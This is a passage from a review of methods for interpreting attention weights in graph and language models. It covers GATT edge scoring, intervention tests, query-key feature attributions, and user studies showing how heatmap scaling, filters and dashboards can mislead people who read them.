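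$$\phi^{v}_{ij}=\sum_{m=1}^{L}\big[A(L)\,A(L-1)\cdots A(m+1)\big]_{vj}\,[A(m)]_{ji}$$

where $[A(m)]_{ji}$ is the edge's weight in layer *m*. The product in brackets collects every route from *j* to the target in the remaining layers. For the last layer no routes remain, and the product is the identity matrix. The calculation is close to rollout, but it scores edges instead of inputs, and it needs no added identity matrix to represent self-reference because a GAT already includes each node in its own neighbourhood.

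The layer average for the same edge is (0.25 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.575. This average doesn't scale down the 0.9, although the last layer passes on only a quarter of what arrived by that route.

The layer average is also the same for every target. If the user selects node 40 instead, that node's own information can use this edge only by going to node 27 in the first layer and back in the last. If the edge back has a weight of 0.1, the GATT score is 0.09, while the layer average is still 0.575. For distant edges, the average also includes weights that cannot affect the selected node. For example, the last-layer weight on the edge from 70 to 40 has no effect on node 27, but it is one of the two weights in that edge's average. A single picture of layer averages can cover the whole graph, whereas a dashboard with GATT scores has to redraw the edges whenever the user selects another node.

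GATT, however, does not account for value vectors. In a one-layer GAT it returns the raw attention weights, so neighbour A in the three-neighbour example would still rank first and C last.

### How well GATT predicts the effect of an edge

Shin and colleagues tested GATT on seven datasets, including citation networks in which the model predicts a paper's topic. They picked 100 target nodes from each and scored every edge that could affect them. Then they weakened the edges one at a time and recorded how far the model's confidence in its original answer fell. These are some of the correlations between score and fall:

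| Network | Dataset | GATT | Layer average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAT, 2 layers | Cora | 0.85 | 0.18 |
| GAT, 3 layers | Cora | 0.86 | 0.10 |
| GAT, 3 layers | PubMed | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| GATv2, 2 layers | Cora | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| GATv2, 3 layers | PubMed | 0.04 | 0.00 |

For GATs, the layer average is hardly better than random scores, which had correlations near zero. Judgments of GAT attention based on this average therefore rely on a poor summary of it, which is the best evidence for recalculating weights before displaying them.

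It is less clear how much of GATT's success comes from attention. An edge close to the target lies on more routes, and those routes have fewer weights to multiply, so the edge tends to score high whatever the network has learned. Shin and colleagues tried a cruder version that adds up an edge's weights over all its occurrences without multiplying the weights along each route. It still reached 0.77 on Cora with two layers, but only 0.42 on PubMed with three.

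A useful control would put equal weights into the GATT formula, so that the scores depend only on the shape of the graph. If the correlation stayed near 0.85, attention would have added almost nothing. Shin and colleagues did not run this comparison. It would be worth running because, in the last layer of their own example, the edges into node 27 all have weights of roughly 0.25, which is what an equal split among four would give.

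The headline correlations also depend on the choice of statistic. On Arxiv, a much larger citation network, GATT's ordinary correlation for a two-layer GAT is 0.78, but its rank correlation is 0.26. GATT seems to identify a few edges with large effects there, but not to rank the rest correctly.

### What the masking test measures

Deleting an edge can produce a graph unlike any in the model's training data. To avoid this, Shin and colleagues kept the edge and set its attention score to zero before the softmax. The edge still receives a positive weight, because the exponential of zero is 1.

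Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, separate two other interventions. An experimenter can delete an edge, after which the softmax redistributes its weight to the remaining edges, or silence its message and leave all the other weights as they were. In the three-neighbour example, where the original result was +0.16, these interventions and the masking test disagree:

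| Neighbour | Delete the edge | Silence the message | Set the score to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.25 | +0.10 | +0.22 |
| B | −0.20 | −0.14 | −0.05 |
| C | +0.40 | +0.36 | +0.16 |

Deleting A's edge raises the result, but setting its message to zero lowers it. The masking test sets an edge's score to zero. C's score is already zero, so masking it has no effect, although deleting its edge more than doubles the result. If an edge has a negative score, masking it increases the edge's weight.

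The masking test therefore measures the effect of setting an edge's score to zero, which is a larger change for edges with high scores. That favours any method based on attention. This bias cannot explain the gap between GATT and the layer average, since both use the same weights, but it is a reason not to read 0.85 as a general measure of faithfulness.

Di Mauro and colleagues found that the choice of intervention matters in trained networks too. They ranked edges once by deletion and once by silencing, then scored each ranking under both interventions. In 9 of 11 combinations of dataset and network, each ranking did better under the intervention used to build it. Only three of the 11 combinations used attention, all of them GATv2 models on molecular data.

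### How far the conclusion carries

In the GATv2 results, a correlation of 0.10 means that GATT's scores account for about 1% of the variation in how much confidence falls. This is too weak to support Shin and colleagues' broad conclusion that attention-based graph networks are "indeed highly explainable" when GATT processes the weights.

They attribute the gap to a GAT's fixed ranking of neighbours, which they suggest makes its weights more predictable. If so, the method works best when a network's attention is less flexible, and switching to GATv2 for its flexibility makes the network harder to explain.

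The masking test may also be part of the problem. The GAT formula shrinks negative scores, so they stay close to zero. GATv2 scores can fall far below zero, and setting them to zero then strengthens edges that the test should weaken.

Shin and colleagues put more emphasis on another measure, the AUC for predicting whether masking an edge changes the predicted class. On Cora with a two-layer GATv2, GATT has an AUC of 0.96 and the layer average has 0.62. This supports their conclusion better, but the measure can be unstable. On PubMed with a two-layer GATv2, random scores had an AUC of 0.13 when it should be near 0.5, which suggests that very few edges changed a prediction.

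The main tests used networks with a single attention head. With eight heads, the correlation for three-layer GATs fell from 0.85 to 0.60 on PubMed, though it stayed at 0.85 for two-layer GATs on Cora. SuperGAT, a GAT variant, reached only 0.12 to 0.17 on Cora. The evidence supports GATT for shallow GATs with few heads. For other networks, it shows mainly that GATT is usually better than the layer average. *Ex-GraphRAG*, a paper on graph-based retrieval for language models, still reports a consensus that attention weights are "unreliable as faithful attributions" (*Ex-GraphRAG*, 2026).

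### Graphs with known answers

Shin and colleagues also used two artificial datasets in which the correct explanation is known. In BA-Shapes, small house-shaped groups of nodes are attached to a random graph. The network predicts a node's place in a house, and the edges of that house are the correct explanation. In Infection, the network predicts how far each node is from the nearest infected one, and the correct explanation is the path between them.

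The table gives the AUC for identifying the correct edges in three-layer networks. Two of the methods, gradients and GNNExplainer, don't use attention weights. GNNExplainer searches for a small set of edges that preserves the prediction.

| Network and dataset | GATT | Layer average | Gradients | GNNExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAT, BA-Shapes | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| GAT, Infection | 0.998 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
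| GATv2, BA-Shapes | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| GATv2, Infection | 0.86 | 0.47 | 0.77 | 0.76 |

BA-Shapes is the easier test for GATT, because the edges of a node's own house are close to it and GATT favours nearby edges. Infection is a more convincing test, because a network can compute the distance to an infected node only if it receives information about that node. The correct path is therefore also likely to be the one the model used. On Infection, GATT is the best of the listed methods for both networks, but it recovered the paths less well for GATv2 than for GAT, even though GATv2 was more accurate (99.9% against 92.7%).

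No method that gives each edge a single score can describe a deep network completely. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022) proved in *Faithful Explanations for Deep Graph Models* that the output of a graph convolutional network with more than one graph layer is not linear in its edges, even for small changes. For example, the contribution of the path from node 70 through node 40 to node 27 depends on the product of two weights, so cutting either edge removes all of it, and cutting both removes no more. A user who adds the two edges' scores will overestimate what the path contributes.

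### Why a head attends where it does

Rollout and GATT trace the effects of attention weights but don't explain why a head gave a word a large weight. A heatmap doesn't explain this either, because each cell shows a single number computed from two long vectors. Two recent methods break that number into parts.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, describe Anthropic's method, query-key attributions. It relies on a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, which splits each of the model's vectors into features. A feature is a direction in the vector that responds to something recognizable, such as the name of an aunt or uncle. The attention score before the softmax is then a sum over pairs of features, one from each position:

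$$\text{score}=\sum_{a,b} f_a\,g_b\,\big(u_a^{\top}W_{QK}\,u_b\big)+\text{bias and error terms}$$

Here $f_a$ and $g_b$ are the strengths of the features at the attending and attended positions, $u_a$ and $u_b$ are their directions, and $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices. Users see the pairs in order of size.

In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". A heatmap could show that the second "Aunt" attends to "Sally". The attributions also show that the heads combined two searches, one for any name and one for names of aunts and uncles.

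Kamath and colleagues then tested this explanation by suppressing the aunt-or-uncle feature on "Sally", but only where the relevant heads compute their scores. The model offered generic aunt names instead. They had to intervene on roughly 3% to 10% of all heads, but on fewer than half as many when they froze the attention of the others. They suspect that other heads compensate when some stop attending, so a user who switches off one head and sees no change should not conclude that the model never used it.

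The method also calculates how much each head contributed to a link between two features. This contribution, called the head loading, is the attention weight multiplied by the effect of the content the head passes on. Unlike a heatmap, it includes the value vectors and can be positive or negative.

Query-key attributions explain attention scores rather than attention weights. A weight also depends on the scores of every other position, and Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find the features that kept a head from attending to those positions. In one multiple-choice question, the model picked 1945 as the end of the Second World War, and the researchers found that heads attended to the option with a "correct answer" feature. They could not fully trace how the model had computed that feature, because part of its input was in the error terms, which the features do not capture. Their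 evidence is a set of case studies, which do not show how often the method gives a readable answer.

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, avoid training a second network. The researcher chooses a feature in advance and collects many pairs of queries and keys, some in which the feature matches and some in which it doesn't, while keeping everything else as similar as possible. The method then subtracts one average from the other:

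$$\Delta C=\mathbb{E}[\,q\,k^{\top}\mid\text{match}\,]-\mathbb{E}[\,q\,k^{\top}\mid\text{no match}\,]$$

A standard matrix decomposition of $\Delta C$ gives the few directions in the query and key vectors that carry the feature.

Lee and colleagues applied this to Llama 3.1-8B with texts that place nine objects in nine boxes and then ask, for example, which box the jam is in. A model could find the box by either of two features, the word "jam" or the jam's place in the list. In the heads they studied, swapping either feature between the correct box and another box moved some of the attention to the other box, and swapping both moved most of it. Swapping random directions had a negligible effect.

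For each box, the display divides the attention score into a part due to the word, a part due to the order, and a remainder. In one head, the order feature wrongly favoured one box and the word feature wrongly favoured another. A user looking only at the final weights could have missed both errors. The remainder shows how much of the score the chosen features leave unexplained.

The main drawback is that researchers have to know what they are looking for, so this method can't reveal an unexpected pattern as a heatmap can. If the directions for word and order overlap, the division between the two also depends on which one the researcher removes first.

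A third approach, in Franco and Crovella's *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (2025), starts from the query and key matrices and isolates small signals in a word's vector that cause a head to attend to it. Another option is to change the model so that there is less to explain. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) does this with further training that makes most attention connections inactive. Accounting for 90% of the attribution between features then took about one-sixteenth as many query-key pairs as in the ordinary GPT-2.

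### What existing dashboards offer

BertViz, exBERT and Dodrio do not trace attention through the layers. The LM Transparency Tool comes closer by displaying attention paths. RetainVis and the traffic dashboard AttnAnalyzer recalculate attention weights before drawing them, but AttnAnalyzer does not trace them through the layers.

For graphs, *InteractiveGNNExplainer* offers GNNExplainer alongside the GAT weights, but not GATT. Shin and colleagues published their code for GATT, which took 924 seconds to score the edges for 10,000 target nodes in the Arxiv dataset, or about a tenth of a second per node. GNNExplainer took more than eight hours. A dashboard could therefore recalculate GATT scores every time the user clicks on a node.

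Query-key attributions appear in Anthropic's own interface, where users can hover over a feature to see what it responds to. Kamath and colleagues hoped that others would add them to the open-source tools for attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how features influence one another. *CLT-Forge* (2026) provides an open interface for these graphs, where users can group features and intervene on them. Attribution graphs normally treat the attention pattern as fixed, so they show that information moved from one word to another but not why the head attended there. Lee and colleagues released code for contrastive covariances, which researchers can run on features they have already defined.

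## How display settings change what users read from an attention map

Users have to read attention weights correctly before anyone can argue about what the weights explain, and that reading depends on choices that are easy to overlook. The developer or the user picks a layer and a head, or averages over several, then sets a scale, a filter, a colour range and, for graphs, a layout. Any of these choices can make the same weights look focused or diffuse.

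### Choosing among 144 maps

A model with 12 layers of 12 heads, such as BERT, produces 144 maps for every input. Suppose a user selects one word in a 20-word sentence and hopes to see it attend to a particular word. If each head picked its top word at random, it would have a 1 in 20 chance of picking that word, so about seven of the 144 maps would show the link. BERT-Large, with 384 maps, would have about 19. Real heads don't pick at random, and many give most of their weight to an attention sink, so the true number will differ. But a user who keeps browsing for a map that shows the expected link has a good chance of finding one.

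*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) warned that inspecting visualizations by eye can lead to cherry-picking, even if unintentional. It attributed this to researchers not measuring what they see and not stating what result would count against their hypotheses. The obvious remedy is to pick a head using one set of sentences, write down what it should do, and check it on another set. BertViz users have to do all of this themselves. AttentionViz plots 200 sentences at once, which should make a one-off pattern easier to recognize, but Yeh and colleagues did not measure whether it helped users choose heads.

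Another remedy is to compare the map with one that ignores the model. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues, 2026) did this for a detector of AI-generated product photos. The study used 200 photos in which an editing tool had changed one area, and scored how well each map picked out that area, with 1 as a perfect score. The detector's raw attention scored 0.39. A plain blob in the middle of the picture scored 0.46, because people tend to edit things near the middle. So a map can highlight the right object without containing any information about the model. Raw attention did contain some, because blurring the areas it highlighted changed the detector's output more than blurring random areas did. This was not clearly true of the blob. Kuturin and colleagues ran no user study, so it is unknown whether seeing such a control would make users more careful.

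Averaging attention weights across heads avoids the choice of a head, but it can hide how focused each head is. If four heads each give 0.85 of their weight to a different word and 0.05 to each of the other three, the average is 0.25 for all four words. A user would conclude that the model attends to nothing in particular.

The video tool in *Attention of a Kiss* has this problem on a larger scale. Its model has 30 layers of 12 heads, so the average that users see first combines 360 maps for each word of the prompt at every step of generation. This average hides the differences between heads, some of which focus sharply on the main object, while others follow the background and many are flat throughout. Users can look at individual maps instead, but eight short videos produced 93,840 of them, which is far too many to look through and enough to contain almost any pattern.

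### Scaling the colours

Here are the attention weights of two target words over the same four words:

| Target | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 | Word 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Y | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

X spreads its attention almost evenly, and Y concentrates on word 1. The next table shows colour strength under four common scaling rules, from 0 (white) to 1 (the darkest shade). The first number is for word 1, and the second is for each of the other words.

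| Scaling rule | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| No scaling | 0.28 / 0.24 | 0.85 / 0.05 |
| Divide by the largest weight in the matrix | 0.33 / 0.28 | 1.00 / 0.06 |
| Divide each row by its own largest weight | 1.00 / 0.86 | 1.00 / 0.06 |
| Stretch each row from its smallest to its largest weight | 1.00 / 0.00 | 1.00 / 0.00 |

The rules all produce arithmetically correct pictures, but X appears as a row of pale cells under the first two and a row of dark cells under the third. Under the last rule, X and Y look identical, although X gives word 1 barely more than an equal share of its attention and Y gives it almost all.

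Scaling can also reverse a ranking. AttnAnalyzer, for example, can divide each row of its traffic grid, which is one time step, by the row's own sum. Since the spatial weights at one step add up to 1, this cancels the temporal weight $\tau_i(t)$ and leaves only the spatial weight $s_i(t,j)$:

$$\frac{\tau_i(t)\,s_i(t,j)}{\sum_m \tau_i(t)\,s_i(t,m)}=s_i(t,j)$$

In the earlier traffic example, row scaling changes one neighbour's cell from 0.018 to 0.9 and the other's from 0.10 to 0.2. The first neighbour looked unimportant but now has the darker cell, and a time step that had almost no weight looks as important as any other.

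Choosing a colour scale is difficult even for researchers who study how people misread displays. In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) showed people words shaded by importance. The largest score in one experiment was 0.405, and they stretched the scale so that this score had the full colour. A word with a score of 0.2 was then shaded at about half the full colour. In one of their charts, the colours exaggerated tiny differences enough to suggest an effect that their statistical test did not find, and they added a footnote to warn readers.

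### How people read shaded words

A fixed scale with a printed legend doesn't solve the scaling problem, because people don't read each colour by itself. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues, 2022) asked 50 crowdworkers to rate from 1 to 7 how important particular words had been to a model. Each person saw 150 short reviews with the words shaded in red. The shading was random, so the ratings should have depended only on the shading.

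Colour did have by far the largest effect on the ratings, but it was not the only influence:

- Longer words got higher ratings, up to about eight letters. A long word has a larger patch of colour.
- Words in longer sentences got lower ratings.
- A word's rank within its sentence mattered as well as its own shade, so the same red looked less important next to darker words.
- Words with strong positive or negative meanings got higher ratings, probably because people partly answered what they themselves found important.

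Some participants also treated very pale shading as no shading. When a surname was lightly coloured, one wrote that the model "probably didn't even notice the last name".

The effect of word length appeared again in a German study and in a third study that used real importance scores instead of random ones. The effect of rank appeared in the third study but not in the German one. None of the three used attention weights, but an attention heatmap over text looks the same to readers, so the same biases probably affect how they read it.

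In the third study, Schuff and colleagues tested two remedies on 60 people. In the first, they replaced the shading with a bar for each word, drawn in a separate strip with fixed marks for 0 and 1. This removed the effect of word length. In the second, they used the earlier ratings to predict which words people would overrate or underrate, and adjusted the colours to compensate. This removed a drift in the ratings over the course of the session, but replaced the word-length bias with a different one. Most of the other biases remained under both remedies. People still judged words relative to one another even when the bars had fixed marks, which the researchers had not expected.

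In their later study of 100 people, Jacovi and colleagues found that shading on one word also changes how important its neighbours look. In a phrase such as "New York", strong colour on "New" could make "York" seem more important, while strong colour on an unrelated neighbour made a word seem less important. The pattern differed between random and real scores, so a designer couldn't simply correct for it. They suggested that researchers look for alternatives to scoring single words but did not test one.

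### Filters and graph layouts

The effect of a filter depends on how many neighbours a node has. With a threshold of 0.1, as in GAMMA-Net's pictures, a node that attends equally to 5 neighbours gives each a weight of 0.2, so all its edges appear. A node that attends equally to 20 neighbours gives each a weight of 0.05, so none of its edges appear and it looks isolated, although it takes information from four times as many neighbours as the first.

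Kuturin and colleagues tested a filter on one of their own maps, which highlights regions that affect the detector. It isn't an attention map, but the filter works the same way. They removed the background below the map's 80th percentile. The share of highlighting inside the edited area rose from 28% to 48%, so the picture looked more precise. But the score for how well the map ranked edited pixels above the rest fell from 0.49 to 0.43, because the filter had also removed correct information. They therefore scored both the filtered map that a viewer would see and the unfiltered one, which more developers could do. Comparing the two scores shows developers how much a filter reduces accuracy, but not whether it misleads people.

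A dashboard could also print the share of attention that the filter hides. A threshold of 0.25 leaves one edge for each target, but it hides 72% of the weight for target X above and 15% for target Y. Without those percentages, the two targets would look equally selective.

Long lines in a graph may mislead people in the same way as long shaded words, but this is a guess, because the experiments on shaded words covered only text. Two roads that ST-GRAT attended to in Los Angeles were 0.9 and 7.64 miles from the target road. If they had equal weights, a street map would draw their lines equally thick, but one would be more than eight times as long and cover that much more of the screen. When a layout algorithm places the nodes by their weights instead, changing the filter or the head can move everything and make it hard to see which weights changed. Keeping the nodes in place would help, as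 would a table of the weights beside the graph. AttnAnalyzer shows a grid next to its map, but Jin and colleagues did not test whether people read the weights more accurately with both.

### Four displays for medical experts

Few studies have tested different displays of the same attention weights with the people who would use them. *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (Carvallo, Parra and colleagues, 2025) did so with five medical experts, who sorted research articles by type, such as systematic reviews and randomized trials. This is routine work at Epistemonikos, a non-profit database of medical evidence, and a browser extension added the displays to its website.

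The model was XLNet, a transformer trained on almost 400,000 articles. It showed its predicted label, the probability it gave that label, and the article's abstract in one of four forms:

- plain text with no highlighting
- a background colour behind each word, darker for more attention
- text brightness, with darker letters for more attention
- a bar under each word, longer for more attention

Each expert labelled 200 articles and, after each one, rated how helpful the highlighted words and the probability had been, from 1 to 5. The highlighted words rated poorly, with averages that peaked at around 3. The probability averaged above 4 for every type of article, whichever display the experts used.

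The experts rated bars lowest for highlighting. Bars averaged 1.75 for systematic reviews, compared with 2.58 for background colour, and 1.62 for randomized trials, compared with 2.34 for text brightness. Bars are a standard recommendation in visualization because people can compare lengths more precisely than shades, but the experts seem to have wanted something they could take in while reading.

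Carvallo and colleagues also measured workload with the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire. Lower scores are better, except for performance, where the experts rated how well they thought they had done.

| Display | Mental demand | Physical demand | Time pressure | Performance | Effort | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 46.1 | 25.3 | 44.2 | 61.6 | 49.7 | 27.8 |
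| Background colour | 37.2 | 24.4 | 36.5 | 55.3 | 42.4 | 30.3 |
| Text brightness | 49.1 | 35.1 | 49.4 | 50.6 | 54.3 | 43.3 |
| Bars | 48.5 | 35.4 | 52.5 | 59.1 | 56.5 | 49.4 |

Background colour had the lowest scores for mental demand and effort. But plain text had the lowest frustration score and the highest self-rated performance, perhaps because the experts already knew the ordinary website. All these differences are uncertain, because the standard deviations ranged from 11 to 31 points and, with only five people, one person's dislike of bars could account for much of the result.

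The low ratings for highlighting are also weaker evidence against attention than they appear. The model's average F1 score was 0.97, so an expert who simply accepted its label would nearly always have been right, and the highlights could add little. The highlights used only the last layer's weights, averaged over all heads. Averaging can obscure heads that focus on a few inputs, and using only the last layer ignores how earlier layers mix information. A different summary of the same attention might have been rated higher.

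Carvallo and colleagues measured how helpful the displays seemed to the experts, but did not report whether the experts labelled articles more accurately or faster with them. Their results don't contradict Schuff and colleagues' finding that bars removed a bias, because a display can be easier to read correctly but less pleasant to use. Carvallo and colleagues favour background colour as the best compromise, but they have tested only whether people prefer it, not whether it improves their decisions.

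### Weights from a parallel path

All of this assumes that the dashboard receives the weights that the model used. That was not quite true in a test by Kuturin and colleagues, where one of their methods, which combines attention weights with gradients, returned a blank map for all 100 images.

The cause was in the software. When Kuturin and colleagues requested the model's attention weights, the software computed them separately, in parallel with the output. These weights came from the same model and image but were not used in the prediction, so the output had no gradient with respect to them. They confirmed this for all 24 layers.

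The weights may still have been correct. If both paths do the same arithmetic, they produce the same numbers, and the researchers did not report any difference. But a heatmap would look normal either way, so the user cannot tell from it whether the two paths agree. Editing a weight in the returned copy to test its importance could also mislead the user, because the prediction would stay the same even if the model needed that weight.

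To fix this, Kuturin and colleagues propose a hook, a small piece of code that captures the weights inside the attention step when the model uses them, but they did not try it. A developer could also multiply the displayed weights by the value vectors and compare the result with the head's output. If the two match, the display is showing the right numbers. At a minimum, the software should report a blank map as a failure, as Kuturin and colleagues' software did, so that users don't take it to mean that nothing mattered.

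### Professionals who trust the display too much

Evidence from other kinds of explanation display suggests that even trained users may miss a misleading scale. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists use one of two popular tools that chart how much each input contributes to a prediction. The researchers tested six common problems by planting faults in the data or asking questions about them. For example, they changed the age of some high earners to 38, which produced a spike in the chart. On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems but rated their confidence in their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

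One participant saw the spike at 38 and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another complained that the charts used different axis ranges. Many of the others missed the difference and misjudged how much each input had contributed. Row scaling in a heatmap can cause the same kind of mistake.

The researchers then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. Only 5.6% could accurately describe what the score axis meant in a chart of a single prediction, and 55% did not understand it at all. Some saw charts with the labels rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared most important. They had less confidence in the model than people who saw the correct charts, but they did not rate it as significantly less ready for use.

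Kaur and colleagues proposed interactive tools that would make people slow down and think. Four years later, *Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) tested that idea with 119 practitioners, who answered questions about a dataset and a model. A control group worked without explanation tools, and the others had either static charts or a full interactive dashboard. People with static charts spent about a fifth as long on the task as the control group, and their answers were 17% less accurate. People with interactive dashboards also settled for plausible but wrong answers, and they found the work more demanding and rated the tools as less usable.

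Both studies used tabular data rather than attention maps, so participants could check a chart against familiar facts about age or income. Users of an attention map often have less to check it against, so there is little reason to expect them to be more careful. The 2024 result matters for attention dashboards because nearly all of them rely on interaction to help users understand the display. In that study's exploratory analysis, participants who answered more accurately also tended to be less confident and more sceptical, and to find their tools harder to use. If that pattern holds for attention displays, users' preferences are a poor guide to which display they read most accurately.

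## Whether editing a graph or an input can confirm what an attention map suggests

Some dashboards let users edit the model's input. A user who suspects that one neighbour caused a prediction can delete that neighbour, rerun the model and see whether the prediction changes. This is a kind of experiment, but most edits change more than the user intended, and users can easily mistake any change in the prediction for confirmation of their guess.

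### What deleting a neighbour measures

In the three-neighbour example, deleting A, the most attended neighbour, raised the result from +0.16 to +0.25, although A's own contribution was positive. Deleting B flipped the prediction.

The result rose without A because most of A's weight passed to B, whose message is strongly positive. Every deletion combines the loss of a neighbour's contribution with the effect of passing on its weight:

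| Neighbour deleted | Loss of its own contribution | Effect of passing on its weight | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.06 | +0.15 | +0.09 |
| B | −0.30 | −0.06 | −0.36 |
| C | +0.20 | +0.04 | +0.24 |

If $z$ is the original result, $\alpha_j$ the neighbour's weight and $m_j$ its message, the total change is

$$\Delta_j=\frac{\alpha_j}{1-\alpha_j}\,(z-m_j)$$

Deleting a neighbour raises the result if its message is below the original result and lowers it if the message is above. A's message of +0.1 favours the class, but it is below the original result of +0.16, so deleting A raises the result. If a neighbour's message equalled the result, deleting it would not change the result, even if it held 90% of the attention.

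Deleting A shows what the model would predict if A did not exist, but not what A contributed. A user who mistook one for the other would conclude that A counted against the class. Silencing A's message, the alternative that Di Mauro and colleagues tested, measures the contribution, and a dashboard could show both numbers.

The difference can be very large in real models. In *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition*, Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026) kept only the tokens with the highest attention weights in every head of a language model. They found the fewest tokens per head that would keep the model's average prediction loss within 5% of normal. For Gemma-7B, that number was 226 when they left the remaining weights unchanged and 7 when they rescaled them to add up to 1. For Mistral-7B, the corresponding numbers were 14 and 8.

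Rescaling helps when the discarded tokens carry much the same content as the ones that remain. In the extreme case, where every token has the same value vector, giving all the weight to one token reproduces the original output exactly. Rescaling can also make the results slightly worse, as in one of the tests on Mistral-7B. The number of tokens a model "needs" therefore depends on what is done with the weights of the others.

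### InteractiveGNNExplainer and paper 1536

Singh and Mukherjea designed *InteractiveGNNExplainer*, which dates from November 2025, around edits to a graph. The user picks a dataset, such as the citation networks Cora and CiteSeer, and one of two models. One is a GAT. The other is a graph convolutional network (GCN), which combines neighbours using fixed weights instead of attention. The dashboard has several linked views:

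- The graph view colours each node by its predicted class and draws the edges that GNNExplainer scores highly as thick green lines.
- A scatterplot of the nodes' learned vectors shows whether the selected node is close to another class.
- A bar chart shows the selected node's input features, and a list gives the true and predicted class of each neighbour.
- An explanation panel lists GNNExplainer's top edges and features. For the GAT, it adds a bar chart of attention weights.

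The attention chart needs a clearer definition. The GAT has eight heads in its first layer and one in its second, and Singh and Mukherjea do not specify which layer the bars represent. They also describe the chart as showing how the selected node weights its neighbours "or is weighted by them". Each weight a node receives is normalised over the connections of the neighbour that assigns it, so a tall bar may only mean that the neighbour has few other connections.

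In the editor, users can add or remove nodes and edges. The model then runs again on the whole graph and every view updates, including the explanation.

The main case study concerns paper 1536 in Cora, a theory paper that the model misclassifies as a neural networks paper. Three of its four neighbours are misclassified in the same way. The user guesses that they caused the error and deletes the edge to one of them, paper 2580. The prediction changes to "Theory". Singh and Mukherjea conclude that the edit confirms GNNExplainer's findings about the edge's influence and is evidence that errors spread between neighbours.

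The edit shows that this prediction is sensitive to that edge, but it cannot confirm anything about an attention map because the model was the GCN, which has no attention. The case study that uses the GAT's attention chart compares explanations of a correct prediction in CiteSeer and includes no edit.

It is also weak evidence for GNNExplainer, which scored three of the four edges 0.74 and the other 0.73, so it did not single out the edge to paper 2580. GNNExplainer looks for edges that preserve the model's prediction, so its scores suggest that deleting any of the four should have a similar effect. But if misclassified neighbours caused the error, deleting the edge to the correctly classified neighbour should not help. Deleting that edge would have tested the two explanations against each other, but Singh and Mukherjea report no deletions of the other three edges.

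A third possibility is that the prediction changed because the paper's own content counted for more, which would happen whichever neighbour the user deleted. In the GCN formula, the weight of the edge between nodes *i* and *j* is $1/\sqrt{d_i d_j}$, where $d$ is a node's number of connections, including one to itself. Paper 1536 has four neighbours, so $d=5$ and its own features have a weight of 1/5. Deleting any one edge raises that weight by 25%, to 1/4, but raises the weights of the remaining neighbours by only 12%.

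Finding one edit that corrects an error is not very surprising either. In *Preserve, Promote, or Attack?*, Sun, Valente and colleagues (2021) built a tool that searches for edits automatically. One mode adds and removes edges until a wrong prediction becomes right, and another looks for changes that make a right prediction wrong. They note that earlier researchers had fooled well-trained graph networks by changing a few edges. If a search can find edits that push a prediction either way, one successful edit is weak evidence of why the model made the original prediction.

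Some editors also let users change the model. *CLARUS* (Metsch, Saranti and colleagues, 2024) presents a platform for graph networks in medicine. After adding or deleting nodes or edges, users can either rerun the same model or retrain it. Only rerunning tests the model that made the original prediction. This distinction also matters when users edit patient records in RetainVis.

Singh and Mukherjea acknowledge that they have only illustrative case studies and that formal user studies are still needed. They also note that new nodes get features that are either copied or set to zero, which can make an edit unrealistic.

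### Overriding attention in a translation model

*Seq2Seq-Vis* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2018) is a debugging tool that lets users edit attention itself in models that turn one sequence into another, such as a German sentence into an English one. The user selects an output word and clicks on the input words that should get more attention. The new weights replace the model's own at that position, and the model produces a new output. In the paper's example, a model that converts dates to a standard format divides its attention between the digits 8 and 9 when writing the year, and the user redirects that attention to the preferred digit.

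Overriding the attention weights tests an attention map more directly than deleting an input. Deleting a word changes every vector that the model computes from it, whereas overriding the attention changes only the weights for one output word, so any change in the output comes from those weights. However, the user may enter weights that the model would never produce, which was one of Wiegreffe and Pinter's objections to Jain and Wallace's experiments.

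In their main debugging example, Strobelt and colleagues did not use the override. The model had translated a German sentence about journeys that begin when it gets dark in the streets, but it left out "dark". The analyst goes through the model stage by stage:

1. The vector for the German word "dunkel" (dark) resembles those of similar words in the training data, so the model seems to have read the word correctly.
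2. The vectors at the relevant point in the English sentence also resemble cases where "dark" comes next.
3. The attention line to "dunkel" is thick, so the analyst rules out an attention error.
4. The model gives "to" a slightly higher probability than "dark" as the next word.
5. The search for the best full sentence keeps only a few candidates at each step, and none of them contains "dark".

The analyst then forces the model to use "dark", gets the correct translation, and concludes that the search was too narrow. But forcing the right word could have repaired the sentence whether the fault was in the attention, the word probabilities or the search. A wider search would have tested the conclusion directly, but Strobelt and colleagues say only that it would probably have worked. The override could have tested step 3. If increasing the attention on "dunkel" even further had put "dark" ahead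 of "to", the attention would have been part of the problem despite the thick line.

A simpler example from the date model is better evidence. Changing "March" to "May" in the input changed the month in the output from 3 to 5. The attention for the month was on "r" and "c" in "March" and on "y" in "May", letters that distinguish the two names. The edit is small and realistic, and someone who had seen the first attention map could have predicted that those letters would matter. However, this is only one pair of dates. Strobelt and colleagues report page views and GitHub stars from the first two months after release, but no controlled test with users.

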